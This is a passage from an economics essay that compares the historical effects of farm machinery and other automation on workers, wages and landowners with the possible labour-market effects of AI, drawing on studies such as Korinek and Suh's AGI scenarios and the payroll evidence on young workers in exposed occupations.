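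Most of the successful adjustment came from people just starting out. Norwegian girls went to university and American girls learned to type. If Eisner's estimates are right, Midwestern farm boys also adjusted at that stage, but by learning to farm with tractors instead of leaving. Porzio and Santangelo's finding that generational differences explain more than half of the move out of farming suggests that this pattern was common. The finding is also consistent with many people moving in mid-career, many of whom would have left farming for better pay without any machine forcing them out.

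Ager told the University of Mannheim (2024) that his findings show how important it is to give workers new skills in good time. The Norwegian evidence supports this advice best for people at the start of their careers, but we can learn little from it about whether retraining at fifty would have helped. Neither the farm workers nor the telephone operators are an example of successful large-scale retraining.

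## Who received the gains from farm machines?

Older farmhands and telephone operators often lost income when machines took over their work, but the machines also let the country produce more with the same number of people. *Engines of Growth* (Steckel and White, 2012) estimates that tractors and related machines added $29.2 billion to American output in 1954, which was 8.0 percent of the total, or about $177 per American.

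### How large was the gain?

Steckel and White imagined that somebody bought every tractor, combine and mechanical picker on American farms in 1954 and removed them, along with the knowledge of how to make them. Farmers would have spent the money on horses and mules but kept their better seeds and fertilisers.

Farming 100 acres with horses took about seven animals, which ate the produce of about 22 of those acres. If farms had still relied on horses in 1954, they would have needed 382 million acres instead of 329 million, even if the country had given up all its crop exports except cotton. With as much labour per acre as in 1909, that land would have taken 14.4 million full-time workers, while farms in 1954 actually used the equivalent of 6 million. Steckel and White valued the labour of the 8.4 million workers released at $1.65 an hour, the average wage in goods-producing industries.

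| Source of the gain | Billions of dollars, 1954 |
|---|---|
| Workers released for other jobs | 27.8 |
| Crops exported instead of fed to horses | 1.0 |
| Crops added to stocks | 0.6 |
| Land left for grazing | 0.2 |
| Less tractor fuel | −0.4 |
| Total | 29.2 |

This estimate is probably too high for the tractor alone. The method counts almost any saving in labour per acre since 1909 as due to machines, including savings from trucks, weedkillers and better farming practices. At the same wage, the hours in Olmstead and Rhode's low estimate for the tractor would be worth only about 1.6 percent of 1954 output. Steckel and White also assume that each worker put in 2,000 hours a year. Using the 1,860 hours they report for 1910 would lower their total to about 7 percent. They also assume that every released worker was as productive as the average worker elsewhere, although some older farm workers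 never took another job.

Other omissions make the estimate too low. Faster harvesting saved crops from bad weather, and allowing for this in corn alone raises the gain to 8.5 percent. The estimate also leaves out the relief from hard physical work. One or two workers had to lift a horse-drawn plough out of the soil at the end of every row.

### What cheaper food was worth

Almost all of the gain came from what former farm workers could produce elsewhere, but those workers did not necessarily receive it. In the economy of 100 workers described earlier, everyone gained from cheaper food, which left them money for shirts. Something similar happened in America, because farmers competed with each other and people bought only a little more food as it got cheaper.

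Food made up 42.5 percent of American household spending in 1901 and 13.1 percent in 2002–03, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Spending on food*. The share has barely changed since, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Food accounted for 12.9 percent of U.S. households’ expenditures in 2024*. Cheaper food explains only part of the fall, because by Engel's law the share would have dropped as people grew richer even if food prices had risen as fast as other prices.

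Cheaper food helps poor households most in proportion to their income. At 2024 spending levels, a 10 percent fall in food prices would save the poorest fifth of American households about 3.3 percent of their income and the richest fifth 0.6 percent, though the richest would save about three times as much in dollars. Between 1996 and 2016, the share of income that the poorest fifth spent on food fell from 41.9 to 32.6 percent, while the middle fifth's share fell from 17 to 13.1 percent, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

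New farm machines can no longer lower shoppers' food bills nearly as much as earlier ones did, because farm prices are now a small part of what food costs.

### Cochrane's treadmill

The agricultural economist Willard Cochrane compared farming to a treadmill to explain why farmers kept adopting better methods without getting much richer. Suppose each farm grows 1,000 bushels of wheat at a cost of 90 cents a bushel, and a new machine cuts the cost to 70 cents.

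| Stage | Price of a bushel | Yearly profit with the machine | Yearly profit without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the machine | $1.00 | – | $100 |
| A few farmers buy it | $1.00 | $300 | $100 |
| Most farmers have it | $0.80 | $100 | −$100 |

The first buyers do well because they are too few to affect the price. As others follow, output grows faster than demand and the price falls. The Canadian Agri-Food Policy Institute's *Farmers as Price Takers* (2005) gives the same reason for the long decline in farm prices. Late adopters buy the machine just to get back to $100, and those who never buy it eventually give up their land. Neighbours who take over that land can spread the cost of a machine over more acres. *The Diffusion of the Tractor in American Agriculture* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2000) found that larger farms and tractor use encouraged each other.

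Now suppose the government holds the price at $1.00. Farmers with the machine keep making $300, so they all want more land. At an interest rate of 5 percent, an extra $200 a year is worth $4,000, and competition raises the price of a farm by about that much. The owner at the time gains $4,000. The next farmer has to borrow the extra $4,000, pays $200 a year in interest on it and is back to a profit of $100. *Farm Land Prices and Farm Technological Advance* (Herdt and Cochrane, 1966) describes how farmers who expect new technology and price supports to raise their incomes bid up the price of land.

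In the tractor's first decades, though, American landowners do not seem to have captured much of the gain. Farmland sold for an average of $69 an acre in 1920, $30 in 1933 and $74 in 1951, according to the USDA Economic Research Service. Other prices rose by about 30 percent between 1920 and 1951, so land lost value in real terms. Starting from 1920, the peak of a wartime boom, somewhat exaggerates the loss. But tractors also made land less scarce, since farmers no longer had to grow feed for more than 20 million horses and mules. This made America less like Samuelson's corn economy, where landowners got nearly everything.

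The farmers who stayed had larger farms but often could not live on what they earned from them. By 1954 almost half of American farm operators had paid jobs off the farm, and more than a million worked over 200 days a year at them. Steckel and White cite the economist Theodore Schultz, who found that farm wages were well below other wages even for people with the same education. Farm families have since caught up, mainly by earning money elsewhere. The USDA estimates that the median farm household had an income of about $95,000 in 2022, compared with about $75,000 for all American households, but made a small loss on farming.

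Hired workers lost much of their steady employment because tractors took over the year-round work before they took over the harvesting. About 3 million people did hired farm work in 1954. More than a third of them worked 25 days or fewer, and the rest averaged 142 days.

Tractor makers probably kept only a small part of the gain. Competition had brought the price of a small tractor below $1,000 by 1917. The real value of machinery and work animals per acre was almost the same in 1954 as in 1910, which suggests that manufacturers mostly took over spending that had gone to horse breeders.

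### Engels' pause

American consumers gained from farm machines partly because wages held up while food got cheaper. In Britain during the Industrial Revolution, wages lagged behind output for decades. The economic historian Robert Allen named this period "Engels' pause" in 2009, after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in the 1840s. In Allen's figures, which cover the whole economy and not only farming, the gap later narrowed:

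| | 1780–1840 | 1840–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in output per worker | 46 percent | 90 percent |
| Growth in real wages | 12 percent | 123 percent |

After the pause ended in 1840, wages grew faster than output per worker, but they had fallen far behind by then. Over the two periods together, output per worker rose by about 177 percent and real wages by about 150 percent. On these figures, wages had still not fully caught up by 1900.

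Historians disagree about the dates because they disagree about what workers paid for food, rent and clothes. Charles Feinstein, whose wage series Allen used, found that working-class living standards rose by less than 15 percent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson had earlier concluded that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850, which would end the pause about twenty years sooner. Acemoglu and Johnson's account, in which wages were flat into the 1820s, is compatible with either date.

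Allen explains the pause by a shortage of capital. New machines and factories made investment very profitable, so income shifted towards the owners of capital. They saved much of it and built more factories, until there was enough capital per worker to raise wages. Nicholas Crafts argued in 2022 that labour's share of national income hardly changed. In his account, wages kept pace with productivity when measured against the prices of what employers sold, but the things workers bought became relatively expensive. Productivity also grew slowly.

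If Crafts is right, Engels' pause is poor evidence that machines shift income from workers to owners. Farming would also have played a larger part in the recovery, because cheap American wheat lowered the price of British bread later in the century. I don't consider either explanation settled, since small changes in the price data change the result a lot.

### Two trials in India

Long-run averages make it hard to separate the effect of a machine from other changes at the time. Two recent experiments in India avoid this problem by giving randomly chosen farmers or villages easier access to machines.

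Brownstone (2025), in *Labor Market Effects of Agricultural Mechanization*, studied rice farming in the state of Telangana. Women there usually plant seedlings by hand, crouching in flooded fields. A drum seeder, a simple plastic device that a farmer rolls over damp soil to drop seeds in rows, makes this work unnecessary. The state government supplied seeders to 205 randomly chosen villages, where farmers could rent one for 250 rupees a day and get training. Government advisers were also promoting the device in the comparison villages, as Brownstone explains in the Mercatus Center's *Steven Brownstone on Agricultural Subsidies, Mechanization, and Historical Land and Labor Institutions*, so the trial measures the added effect of the rentals and extra training.

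The area sown with drum seeders rose from about 14 to 50 acres per village. Farmers hired 7 percent less female labour per acre, harvested at least as much rice and made 6 percent more profit overall. The pay for transplanting an acre by hand fell by 6 percent, so farmers who did not use drum seeders also benefited.

Brownstone found no sign that the women who lost work quickly found other jobs. Only 2.5 percent of the women worked outside their own village in the main season. In villages without the rentals, women wanted about four more days of government relief work per fortnight than they could get. In villages with the rentals, the shortfall was about two days larger. Village leaders had expected no harm to the women, since everyone complained of a labour shortage. Transplanting wages had risen by nearly 45 percent in real terms over the previous decade.

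Brownstone combined these results with survey data on who owns land and who works for wages. The poorest fifth of households lost income, and the largest landowners gained the most. More than half of the labourers came from families with some land, so many households both lost wages and gained farm profits. ATAI's *Leveraging local governments to support rice mechanization in India* reports higher profits in both years of the trial.

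The loss is large for a woman whose work disappears altogether. IFPRI's *Sowing change* (2025) calculates that machine sowing removes about 124 hours of women's work per acre, worth 3,720 rupees at typical wages.

Caunedo and Kala (2021), in *Mechanizing Agriculture*, ran a lottery among about 7,100 farmers in Karnataka and gave the winners vouchers for renting tractors and other equipment. Winners used machines for an extra 1.4 hours per acre, all of it to prepare the land. But they saved most of the labour later in the season, partly because deeper tillage leaves fewer weeds to pull. Per acre, men in the farmer's family worked 2.3 fewer days, women in the family 1.5 fewer, and hired women 4.4 fewer. The number of days hired men worked did not clearly change.

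The farm families mostly benefited from this. They spent less time supervising workers, and their income from outside farming rose by 3.6 percent. In Caunedo and Kala's model, their total benefit equals 7.6 percent of their consumption, two thirds of it as leisure. That figure excludes the hired women, who were not paid for their days off.

Neither trial could show cheaper food, the gain that mattered most in America. A few hundred villages produce too little rice to affect its price, so landless labourers lost wages without paying less for food. If the whole country adopted the machines, cheaper rice might make up for some of those lost wages.

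### Relief, schools, subsidies, unions and land

In 1970 the economists Andrew Schmitz and David Seckler calculated that the tomato harvester had produced enough gains to compensate the displaced pickers in full and still leave a large surplus. The pickers received no such payment. A machine can therefore make a country richer overall while leaving particular people poorer, unless a policy or institution moves part of the gain to them.

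Poor relief supported unemployed labourers in England around 1830, but it also helped their employers. The historian George Boyer has shown that farmers who dominated parish government could lay off labourers in winter and let other local taxpayers share the cost of supporting them. Brownstone simulated a modern version for Telangana, in which government relief work replaces half of the lost jobs. In the simulation, relief work reduces the fall in transplanting wages from 6.3 percent to 5.5 percent. Because wages stay higher, machines save farmers more money, and mechanisation increases by 30 percent.

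Schooling doesn't raise this season's wage, but it gives the next generation other choices. The share of young Americans who finished high school rose from about 9 percent in 1910 to about half in 1940, while offices were hiring many of them. Farm boys in the Midwestern counties with the most tractors seem to have benefited less, since Eisner found that they got less schooling. In Brownstone's simulations, better access to other jobs has a much larger effect than relief work. It nearly triples mechanisation and more than triples the gain in productivity, because the women who leave the fields produce something elsewhere.

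American farm subsidies in the 1930s went mainly to landowners. *The New Deal and the Diffusion of Tractors in the 1930s* (Fishback, Kantor and Sorensen, 2005) reviews evidence that paying farmers to plant less did almost nothing for local shops, whereas spending on public works and relief helped them. In the South, counties with higher farm payments also had higher infant mortality among both black and white families, as we would expect if owners gained while tenants and labourers lost work. Fishback and his co-authors also find that the payments probably sped up the spread of tractors, though they are more confident that the New Deal's cheap farm loans did.

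Unions can bargain for a share of the gains when employers bring in machines. In 1960 the Pacific Coast dockworkers' union accepted labour-saving equipment, and in return employers protected the existing workers from layoffs and paid into a fund for early retirement. American farm workers were much less likely to get such a deal, because the 1935 law that protected union organising excluded them.

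Land ownership most directly affected who gained, since a family that owns its fields keeps the profit from a machine even if it loses wages. In the Depression, owning land also gave people somewhere to stay. But a late buyer who paid a high price for the land may gain little, as the treadmill example shows.

### Is bargaining power more important than technology?

The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank that focuses on workers, goes further and argues that who gains depends on power in the labour market and hardly on technology. In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*, Bivens and Zipperer (2024) argue that if changing jobs took no effort or money, an employer who paid too little would lose all its workers, and only changes in supply and demand could move wages. Because changing jobs does take effort and money, employers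 can pay less and keep most of their staff. Many wages are then possible at the same level of employment, and unions, minimum wages and low unemployment help determine which one workers get.

Bivens and Zipperer point out that American productivity and typical pay grew faster in the decades after the Second World War than they have recently, and that unemployment was lower. Productivity growth also sped up in the late 1990s as the internet spread, and low unemployment brought most workers good pay rises. They blame later stagnation on weaker unions, a falling real minimum wage and too much unemployment. They concede that AI could prove them wrong, but see no evidence of it yet. The Economic Policy Institute (2026) still held this view in May 2026. The Roosevelt Institute's *Good Labor Policy Is Good Technology Policy* (2024) similarly concludes that stronger rights to organise would do more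 for workers than rules for each new technology.

The history is good evidence that fast productivity growth need not hurt workers. It is weaker evidence that technology is neutral, because average productivity combines the effects of tools that help workers and machines that replace them. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots lowered wages in the areas that adopted them, but did not find that computers did.

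Telangana is a more direct counterexample. Farmers there bid against each other for women to transplant rice, and no union or labour law changed when the drum seeders arrived. Wages fell because the village needed fewer days of work. Bivens and Zipperer could reply that the women were already in a weak position because they had almost nowhere else to work. Brownstone's simulations support that point. So the machine caused the fall in wages, and the lack of other jobs made it worse.

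Machines also change bargaining power. A union of transplanters might have kept the old wage for a time, but each rupee it won would have made renting a drum seeder more attractive, just as scarcer labour made the tomato harvester more attractive in California. Jobs in the next village would have protected the women better, because the women could have taken those jobs even after the farmers switched to drum seeders.

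## Could human labour lose its value as the labour of horses did?

Other jobs protect people when a machine takes over their work, but the horses on American farms had no other jobs. The number of farm horses and mules peaked at 26.7 million in 1918, and by 1960 fewer than 3 million draft animals were left, according to Olmstead and Rhode. The cropland used to grow feed for working animals in towns and on farms shrank from about 93 million acres in 1915 to 5 million in 1960.

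### Why horses found no new work

Earlier machines had created work for horses. After England began building canals around 1750, the country's demand for horses held steady or grew because cheap transport attracted much more cargo, according to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*. Some people had expected transport to need far fewer horses, since a horse can pull about 50 times as much cargo along a canal as on a road. Railways then ruined the coach trade, and the number of daily coaches between Liverpool and Manchester fell from 29 in early 1830 to one by 1833. But rail passengers and freight still had to get to and from the station, and the number of horses working in English transport quadrupled between 1851 and 1901.

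The petrol engine could do the local hauling too, and eventually nearly everything else a horse did on a farm, so the extra demand for this work went to machines. According to Olmstead and Rhode's figures, the total pulling power on American farms grew more than fourfold between 1910 and 1960, while the part that animals supplied fell by 85 percent.

The money people saved on food and transport helped create jobs in schools and hospitals that farmhands' children could learn to do but horses could not.

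Cheaper food helped horses in one way, by lowering the cost of feeding them. The price of hay halved between 1910 and 1930. Horses also became cheaper, and by 1925 their price, adjusted for inflation, was less than half its 1915 level. Both changes kept horses competitive for longer, but tractors kept improving.

Few horses went straight from the field to the slaughterhouse. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from farms in 1940, only 6 percent went to federally inspected meat plants, partly because many farmers were attached to their old animals. Most of the decline came from reduced breeding. By 1931, breeders were raising only about half the colts needed to replace the animals that died. The average age of working animals rose from about 9 years in 1923 to over 12 by 1935.

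### Leontief's comparison

The economist Wassily Leontief, who won the Nobel prize in 1973, thought human workers could lose their value as horses did. Leontief (1983) set out the argument in a chapter of *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* that the blog Fabius Maximus (2015) reprints. The machines of the Industrial Revolution replaced muscle but needed people to control them, so demand for mental work grew and wages rose. Computers replace mental work as well. In principle, he wrote, a machine could replace any worker who follows specific instructions, so the role of people as the most important factor of production was "bound to diminish".

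Leontief argued that workers who lose jobs in one industry will not necessarily find them in another, any more than displaced horses could necessarily have found other productive work. He thought lower wages would only delay the replacement of workers by machines, just as smaller rations of oats could have delayed the replacement of horses by tractors, because machines can keep improving while there is a limit to how little a person can live on. He accepted that people spend more on services as they grow richer, and that this had created jobs. But he expected the shift to services to slow once they made up 60, 70 or 90 percent of output, while computers went on replacing service workers.

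He also warned that labour productivity can be misleading. If a telephone exchange handles the same number of calls with ever fewer operators, calls per operator keep rising until the last operator leaves. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*, Leontief (1979) made the same point about horses. The harvest per horse rose as tractors replaced horses, even though horses were becoming less economical relative to tractors.

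American unemployment was above 10 percent in September 1982, when Leontief published an earlier version of his warning, but it has since fallen to 5.5 percent or lower several times (Conversable Economist, 2016). His fears were wrong about the decades that followed, which is good evidence that the computers of those decades left people plenty to do. It is much weaker evidence about more capable machines, since warnings about horses had also been wrong for a long time before 1918.

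### How people differ from horses

Unlike horses, people can own property. If machines take over most work, the income goes to whoever owns the machines, land and power stations, and someone with enough shares can live well without a wage. Ownership protects a person's income but not the value of their labour, and it does little for a household that lives on wages alone.

People can also vote. Leontief joked that if horses could have voted, Congress might well have paid to put all 20 million unemployed ones out to pasture. He proposed shorter hours for people, with income from outside the labour market, like social security, to replace the lost pay. Raising hourly wages instead would only make employers replace workers sooner. Voting is probably the best protection that people have and horses lacked, but it doesn't guarantee that help reaches those who lose work. New Deal farm payments, for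 example, went mainly to landowners.

A lasting fall in wages need not reduce total spending, because the owners of machines can buy the output themselves or use it to build more machines. Their spending could replace that of workers, who some people argue are customers the economy cannot do without. A sudden loss of wages could still cause a slump, as in the economy of 100 workers described earlier.

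The ability to learn new tasks has mattered most so far, but Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, question how long it can protect people. They argue that new jobs are mostly new combinations of old basic tasks. A prompt engineer, for example, decides what result is wanted, writes a request to an AI system, reads the answer and judges whether to try again. People could do all of these things long before the job existed. A machine that can do each basic task could also do new jobs made from those tasks, so learning would help people only while they pick up the new job sooner or more cheaply than the machine.

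Customers sometimes want a human being to do the work, just as people still want horses for recreation. In 1999 the United States had 5.3 million horses and similar animals, about a fifth of the number on farms in 1918, and almost all were for recreation. Korinek and Suh call jobs that depend on this preference for humans "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough such jobs can keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. But they add that people may not want to keep human judges if AI judges prove fairer, or may be unable to tell a robot priest from a human one. Demand for human company is surely greater than demand for recreational horses, but nobody knows how many jobs of this kind there would be.

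When horses lost value, breeders raised fewer of them, and the smaller supply supported the price of those that remained. The number of people looking for work doesn't fall like that when wages do, so people are in a worse position in this respect.

### Comparative advantage and the cost of living

Economists often answer Leontief with the principle of comparative advantage, which says that people can still have useful work even if a machine is better at everything. The economic historian Joel Mokyr and two colleagues wrote in 2015 that this principle "strongly suggests that most workers will still have useful tasks to perform".

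Suppose a machine can write 20 reports or cook 40 meals in a day, while a person can write one report or cook 10 meals. The machine is 20 times as productive as the person at writing reports but only four times as productive at cooking. If machines are scarce and hiring one costs $200 a day, a report costs $10 and a meal costs $5, leaving out ingredients and other costs. A person would earn $10 a day writing reports but $50 a day cooking. People therefore cook, which frees machines to write.

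The cook earns $50 because hiring a machine to cook the same 10 meals would cost $50. This wage depends on machines being scarce. If manufacturers can build many more of them cheaply, competition drives down the price of hiring one, and the cook's wage falls with it.

| Per day | Machines scarce | Machines plentiful |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring a machine | $200 | $40 |
| Price of a report | $10 | $2 |
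| Price of a meal | $5 | $1 |
| Cook's wage | $50 | $10 |
| Rent of a room | $15 | $15 |
| Left after rent | $35 | Nothing, and $5 short |

The cook's wage still buys ten meals or five reports, so cheap machines have not made the cook poorer in terms of what machines produce. But rent stays at $15 while other prices fall by 80 percent, because nobody can manufacture land and, in this example, the owners of machines want it for data centres, warehouses and larger houses. The cook still has a comparative advantage in cooking but can no longer afford a room. Electricity could have the same effect if machines use most of it and power companies cannot expand fast enough.

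*Learning (more) from horse employment history* makes a similar calculation for a horse that ploughs one acre a day, freeing a tractor to haul 10 ton-miles of goods. Keeping the horse is profitable only if that hauling earns more than the horse's upkeep costs per day. Feed became cheaper, but the author suggests in a comment below the essay that shelter, veterinary care and the farmer's time did not.

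Workers also need equipment, and investors can build robots instead. The same author sketches a simple model of this choice. If labour has its traditional weight of two thirds in production, wages fall unless technology that helps workers improves at least a third as fast as robots do. If that technology improved by 2 percent a year and robots by 10 percent, the model implies that wages would fall by about 2 percent a year.

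### What if machines can do every task?

Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh built the most detailed of these models. It concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can perform every task people can. They divide work into tasks that differ in how much computing they need, and machines take over the simplest first. People can do any task, but machines can do only those that have been automated. A surplus of one task does little to make up for a shortage of another.

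Let Φ be the share of tasks that machines can do, K the amount of capital and L the number of workers, with capital measured so that one unit does as much as one worker in an automated task. Labour is scarce, and earns more than capital, as long as

K/L > Φ/(1 − Φ)

With ten units of capital per worker, labour stays scarce until machines can do ten elevenths of all tasks, or about 91 percent. Their formula gives the following results for one such case, in which tasks are especially hard to substitute for one another. Output and wages both start at 1.

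| Share of tasks automated | Output | Wage | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100 percent |
| 50 percent | 2.4 | 2.4 | 100 percent |
| 83 percent | 8.6 | 6.7 | 78 percent |
| 87 percent | 10.4 | 4.4 | 43 percent |
| 91 percent | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9 percent |

Wages rise nearly sevenfold, then fall back to their starting level while people are still needed for 9 percent of tasks. By then so many workers are competing for the remaining tasks that some have to do work machines can also do, and an extra worker is worth no more than an extra machine.

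This calculation holds capital fixed. In reality, higher profits would lead to more investment, which makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, so wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of that race:

| Scenario | Assumption | Wages | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year, and some always remain | Grow by about 2 percent a year | Falls slightly |
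| Baseline AGI | Machines can do everything in 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 | Falls towards zero |
| Aggressive AGI | Machines can do everything in 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years | Falls towards zero |
| Bout of automation | Machines quickly take over many tasks, but hard ones remain | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 | Falls, then steadies |

In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. This figure follows from an assumption that each machine produces half its own value in new output every year, so it is not a forecast. The model also has a single typical household that supplies all the labour and owns all the capital, so it grows rich while wages collapse. Whether real people would become poor depends on who owns the machines and how much governments redistribute, and the model leaves out both.

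*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) assumes that AGI can do all economically valuable work with enough computing power, and that computing power keeps expanding. Restrepo separates "bottleneck" work, which is essential for unhindered growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. Machines end up doing all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, even though machines could do it, because computing power is worth more elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reports his suggestion that machines may never take over many of today's jobs because growth may not depend on those jobs.

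In Restrepo's model, wages end up equal to the value of the computing power needed to do the same work, just as the cook earned what it cost to hire a machine. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, but people can still have jobs and even good pay. If total wages stay at $100 while output grows from $150 to $15,000, the labour share falls from 67 percent to under 1 percent without anyone taking a pay cut. This is less bleak for workers than the wage collapse in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, but wages could still be too low to cover a person's living costs.

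### Tasks that only people can do

In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, by contrast, human labour keeps its value because some tasks always remain too hard for machines. If a hospital has unlimited diagnoses but too few nurses, more computing power helps it treat hardly any more patients, and nurses become very valuable. Baumol's account of teachers and musicians is based on a similar idea.

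If capital were unlimited and tasks were as hard to substitute for one another as in the four simulations, wages would be 100 times their level without machines when machines could do 90 percent of tasks. At 99 percent, they would be 10,000 times that level, but at 100 percent they would fall back to it. Capital is never unlimited, so nobody should expect wages like these, but the example shows how much wages can depend on whether a few tasks remain that only people can do.

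Wages can stop growing even while some tasks remain for people, if machines take over the others too fast. On Korinek and Suh's figures, faster automation raises long-run wage growth until machines are taking over 9 percent of the remaining tasks each year. Above that rate wage growth slows, and at 18 percent it stops.

Scarce land, minerals or energy can also undo the result. When Korinek and Suh let such a fixed resource earn 10 percent of all income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario, and after 25 years labour is no longer scarce. The fixed resource limits how much capital is worth building, so automation eventually overtakes investment. But if AI also speeds up research, wages can start rising again after a collapse. Korinek and Suh think both effects are likely but did not combine them in one model, so their work does not show which would be stronger.

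The history of the tractor supports both sides. A 1915 tractor-sales booklet said that "some horses will always have to be kept". Corn farms still used horses through the early 1920s because tractors could not cultivate between the rows, and in 1940 just over half of American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor. But the few remaining tasks protected horses only until engineers found ways to mechanise them.

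Economists disagree about which situation AI will create. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes Korinek as saying that if the attempt to build AGI succeeds, "we are not looking at another Industrial Revolution". On 28 June 2026 the Wall Street Journal published a discussion between Korinek, Martha Gimbel and David Autor, whose work on new job titles appears above. Autor argued that technology creates new expertise and new work as well as automating. According to MIT News' *Is an AI Jobs Apocalypse Coming?*, he did not expect a world in which "human judgment, moral reasoning, empathy and know-how have no economic value".

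Korinek and Autor disagree less than they seem to. Korinek's warning applies if AI can do everything people do, while Autor doubts that human abilities will lose their value. The past century, in which new work kept appearing, supports Autor's view well. But a skill can have some economic value and still not pay enough to live on, as with the cook.

### When the farming precedent would fail

Displaced workers could fail to find decent jobs even if machines did not do everything. Machines would, however, have to do both the old tasks and most new ones for less than a person needs to live on, and spread faster than investment raises the value of the remaining human work. Expensive land or energy would make this outcome more likely by raising the cost of living and limiting investment. Laws or customers that reserve enough work for people could prevent it.

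Farm machinery did not come close to meeting these conditions for people, because a tractor could not do the jobs that were growing in towns. Together, cars, trucks and tractors met nearly all of these conditions for horses.

Automation could also lower wages for a time before they recover, as in the bout-of-automation scenario. A fifty-five-year-old who loses a job at the start might retire before the recovery. A long record of rising wages would not rule out a later collapse. In the fixed-capital example above, an economist looking back when machines could do 80 percent of tasks would have seen only rising wages.

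## Is AI following the pattern of farm machinery?

By December 2026, AI systems can do a large part of the work that people do on computers. The economist Noah Smith writes on his blog Noahpinion that software engineers write less and less of their own code and spend more time telling AI what to write. AI has also solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, Furman (2026) describes a system he built that can write an economics paper from a brief instruction in two to ten hours. He considers the papers decent, and thinks AI can write very good briefings with essentially no human input.

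AI is much further behind in physical work. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* quotes a Stanford scientist who says that the experiments labs can automate are mostly in chemistry, and that work with animals is much harder. So today's AI can't do everything people do, as the machines in Korinek and Suh's bleakest scenarios can. But it could still reduce the need for office workers, as the tractor did for farm workers.

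### AI and the tractor compared

| | Farm machines | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of adoption | Just over half of American farms still had horses or mules but no tractor in 1940, 23 years after the Fordson | Nearly half of American workers used AI within about three years of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 |
| Range of tasks | Field work and hauling, and at first only part of that | Much of the work done on a computer, but little physical work |
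| Growing industries | Tractors could do almost none of the work in offices, schools and hospitals | AI can do much of the work in offices and software, but much less in construction and care |
| Cost of moving | Often a new home as well as a new trade | Lower starting pay for the most exposed graduates |

Chicago Booth Review reports that generative AI has spread faster than any other technology with comparable modern data, including the personal computer and the internet. But adoption figures for AI and tractors measure different things. A farmer who bought a tractor had usually reorganised the farm around it, while an office worker can ask a chatbot to tidy up an email and otherwise work as before. Language Log's *AI* quotes a 2025 report by the Budget Lab at Yale, a policy research centre, which notes that computers didn't become common in offices until nearly a decade after they went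 on sale. The usage figures for AI therefore probably overstate how much work it has taken over so far. They also suggest that further change could happen quickly, since most offices already have the equipment.

The most important difference for the argument from farming is that AI also affects the industries where employment grew. Most of the employment share that farming lost went to offices, shops, services and the professions, whose work tractors couldn't do. AI is now taking over tasks in many of those jobs. A junior analyst who can't find work at a bank may find that insurers and consultancies have also cut junior hiring.

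Some kinds of work that AI can't yet do are growing. Smith cites The Economist's estimate that five industries involved in building data centres have added about 320,000 more jobs since 2023 than broader trends would suggest. Average hourly earnings at electrical contractors rose by nearly 8 percent in the year to June. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* describes a longer-term prediction by Alex Imas, an economist at the University of Chicago. He expects that as AI makes services cheaper, people will spend the savings on teaching, care, hospitality and live performance, where customers want a human being. When food became cheap, people similarly spent the savings on other things.

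There is already some evidence of what workers lose when they have to move into other kinds of work. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, finds that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings by 13 percent among new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees. Part of the loss came from graduates moving into lower-paying sectors. After telephone exchanges were automated, girls who reached working age ended up in occupations that paid only about 1 percent less. The two studies measure pay differently, so the comparison is rough. Early losses can also be temporary. Norwegian women from districts with milking machines started out behind but were ahead after 20 years.

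### Young workers in exposed occupations

The most detailed evidence of harm comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), first published in 2025 and updated in August 2026. It uses records from ADP, a payroll-processing company. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees each month. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how many of their tasks a language model could do or help with.

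Total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4 percent in the most exposed group, so there is no sign of mass displacement. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three.

The study's main figure combines these two changes. If each set of occupations had started with 100 young workers, the exposed set would now have 89 and the other 110. Young workers' employment in exposed occupations is therefore 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the other set. The shortfall was 15 percent in July 2025. Workers over 30 show no comparable gap.

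This measure can overstate the loss. If ten young people who would have become programmers become electricians instead, the exposed set loses ten workers and the other set gains ten, so the gap is 20 even though nobody is out of work. Such moves can't fully explain the gap, because total employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the sample fell by about 2 percent while employment in every older age group grew.

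The gap comes from hiring. Young workers became less likely to leave or lose their jobs in both exposed and other occupations, but firms cut back more on hiring them in exposed ones. American farming and German car plants also shrank largely by taking on fewer young people. In those cases the young often found better work elsewhere, and older workers had the most to lose. So far AI seems to have been harder on beginners, who have had trouble getting jobs while experienced workers have kept theirs.

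Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several other explanations. The gap remains when they leave out technology firms or computer occupations, and it hardly changes when they account for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates. The losses are also concentrated in occupations where people use the AI model Claude to do tasks for them. Young workers' employment shows no similar decline in occupations where people mostly use it to help with their own work.

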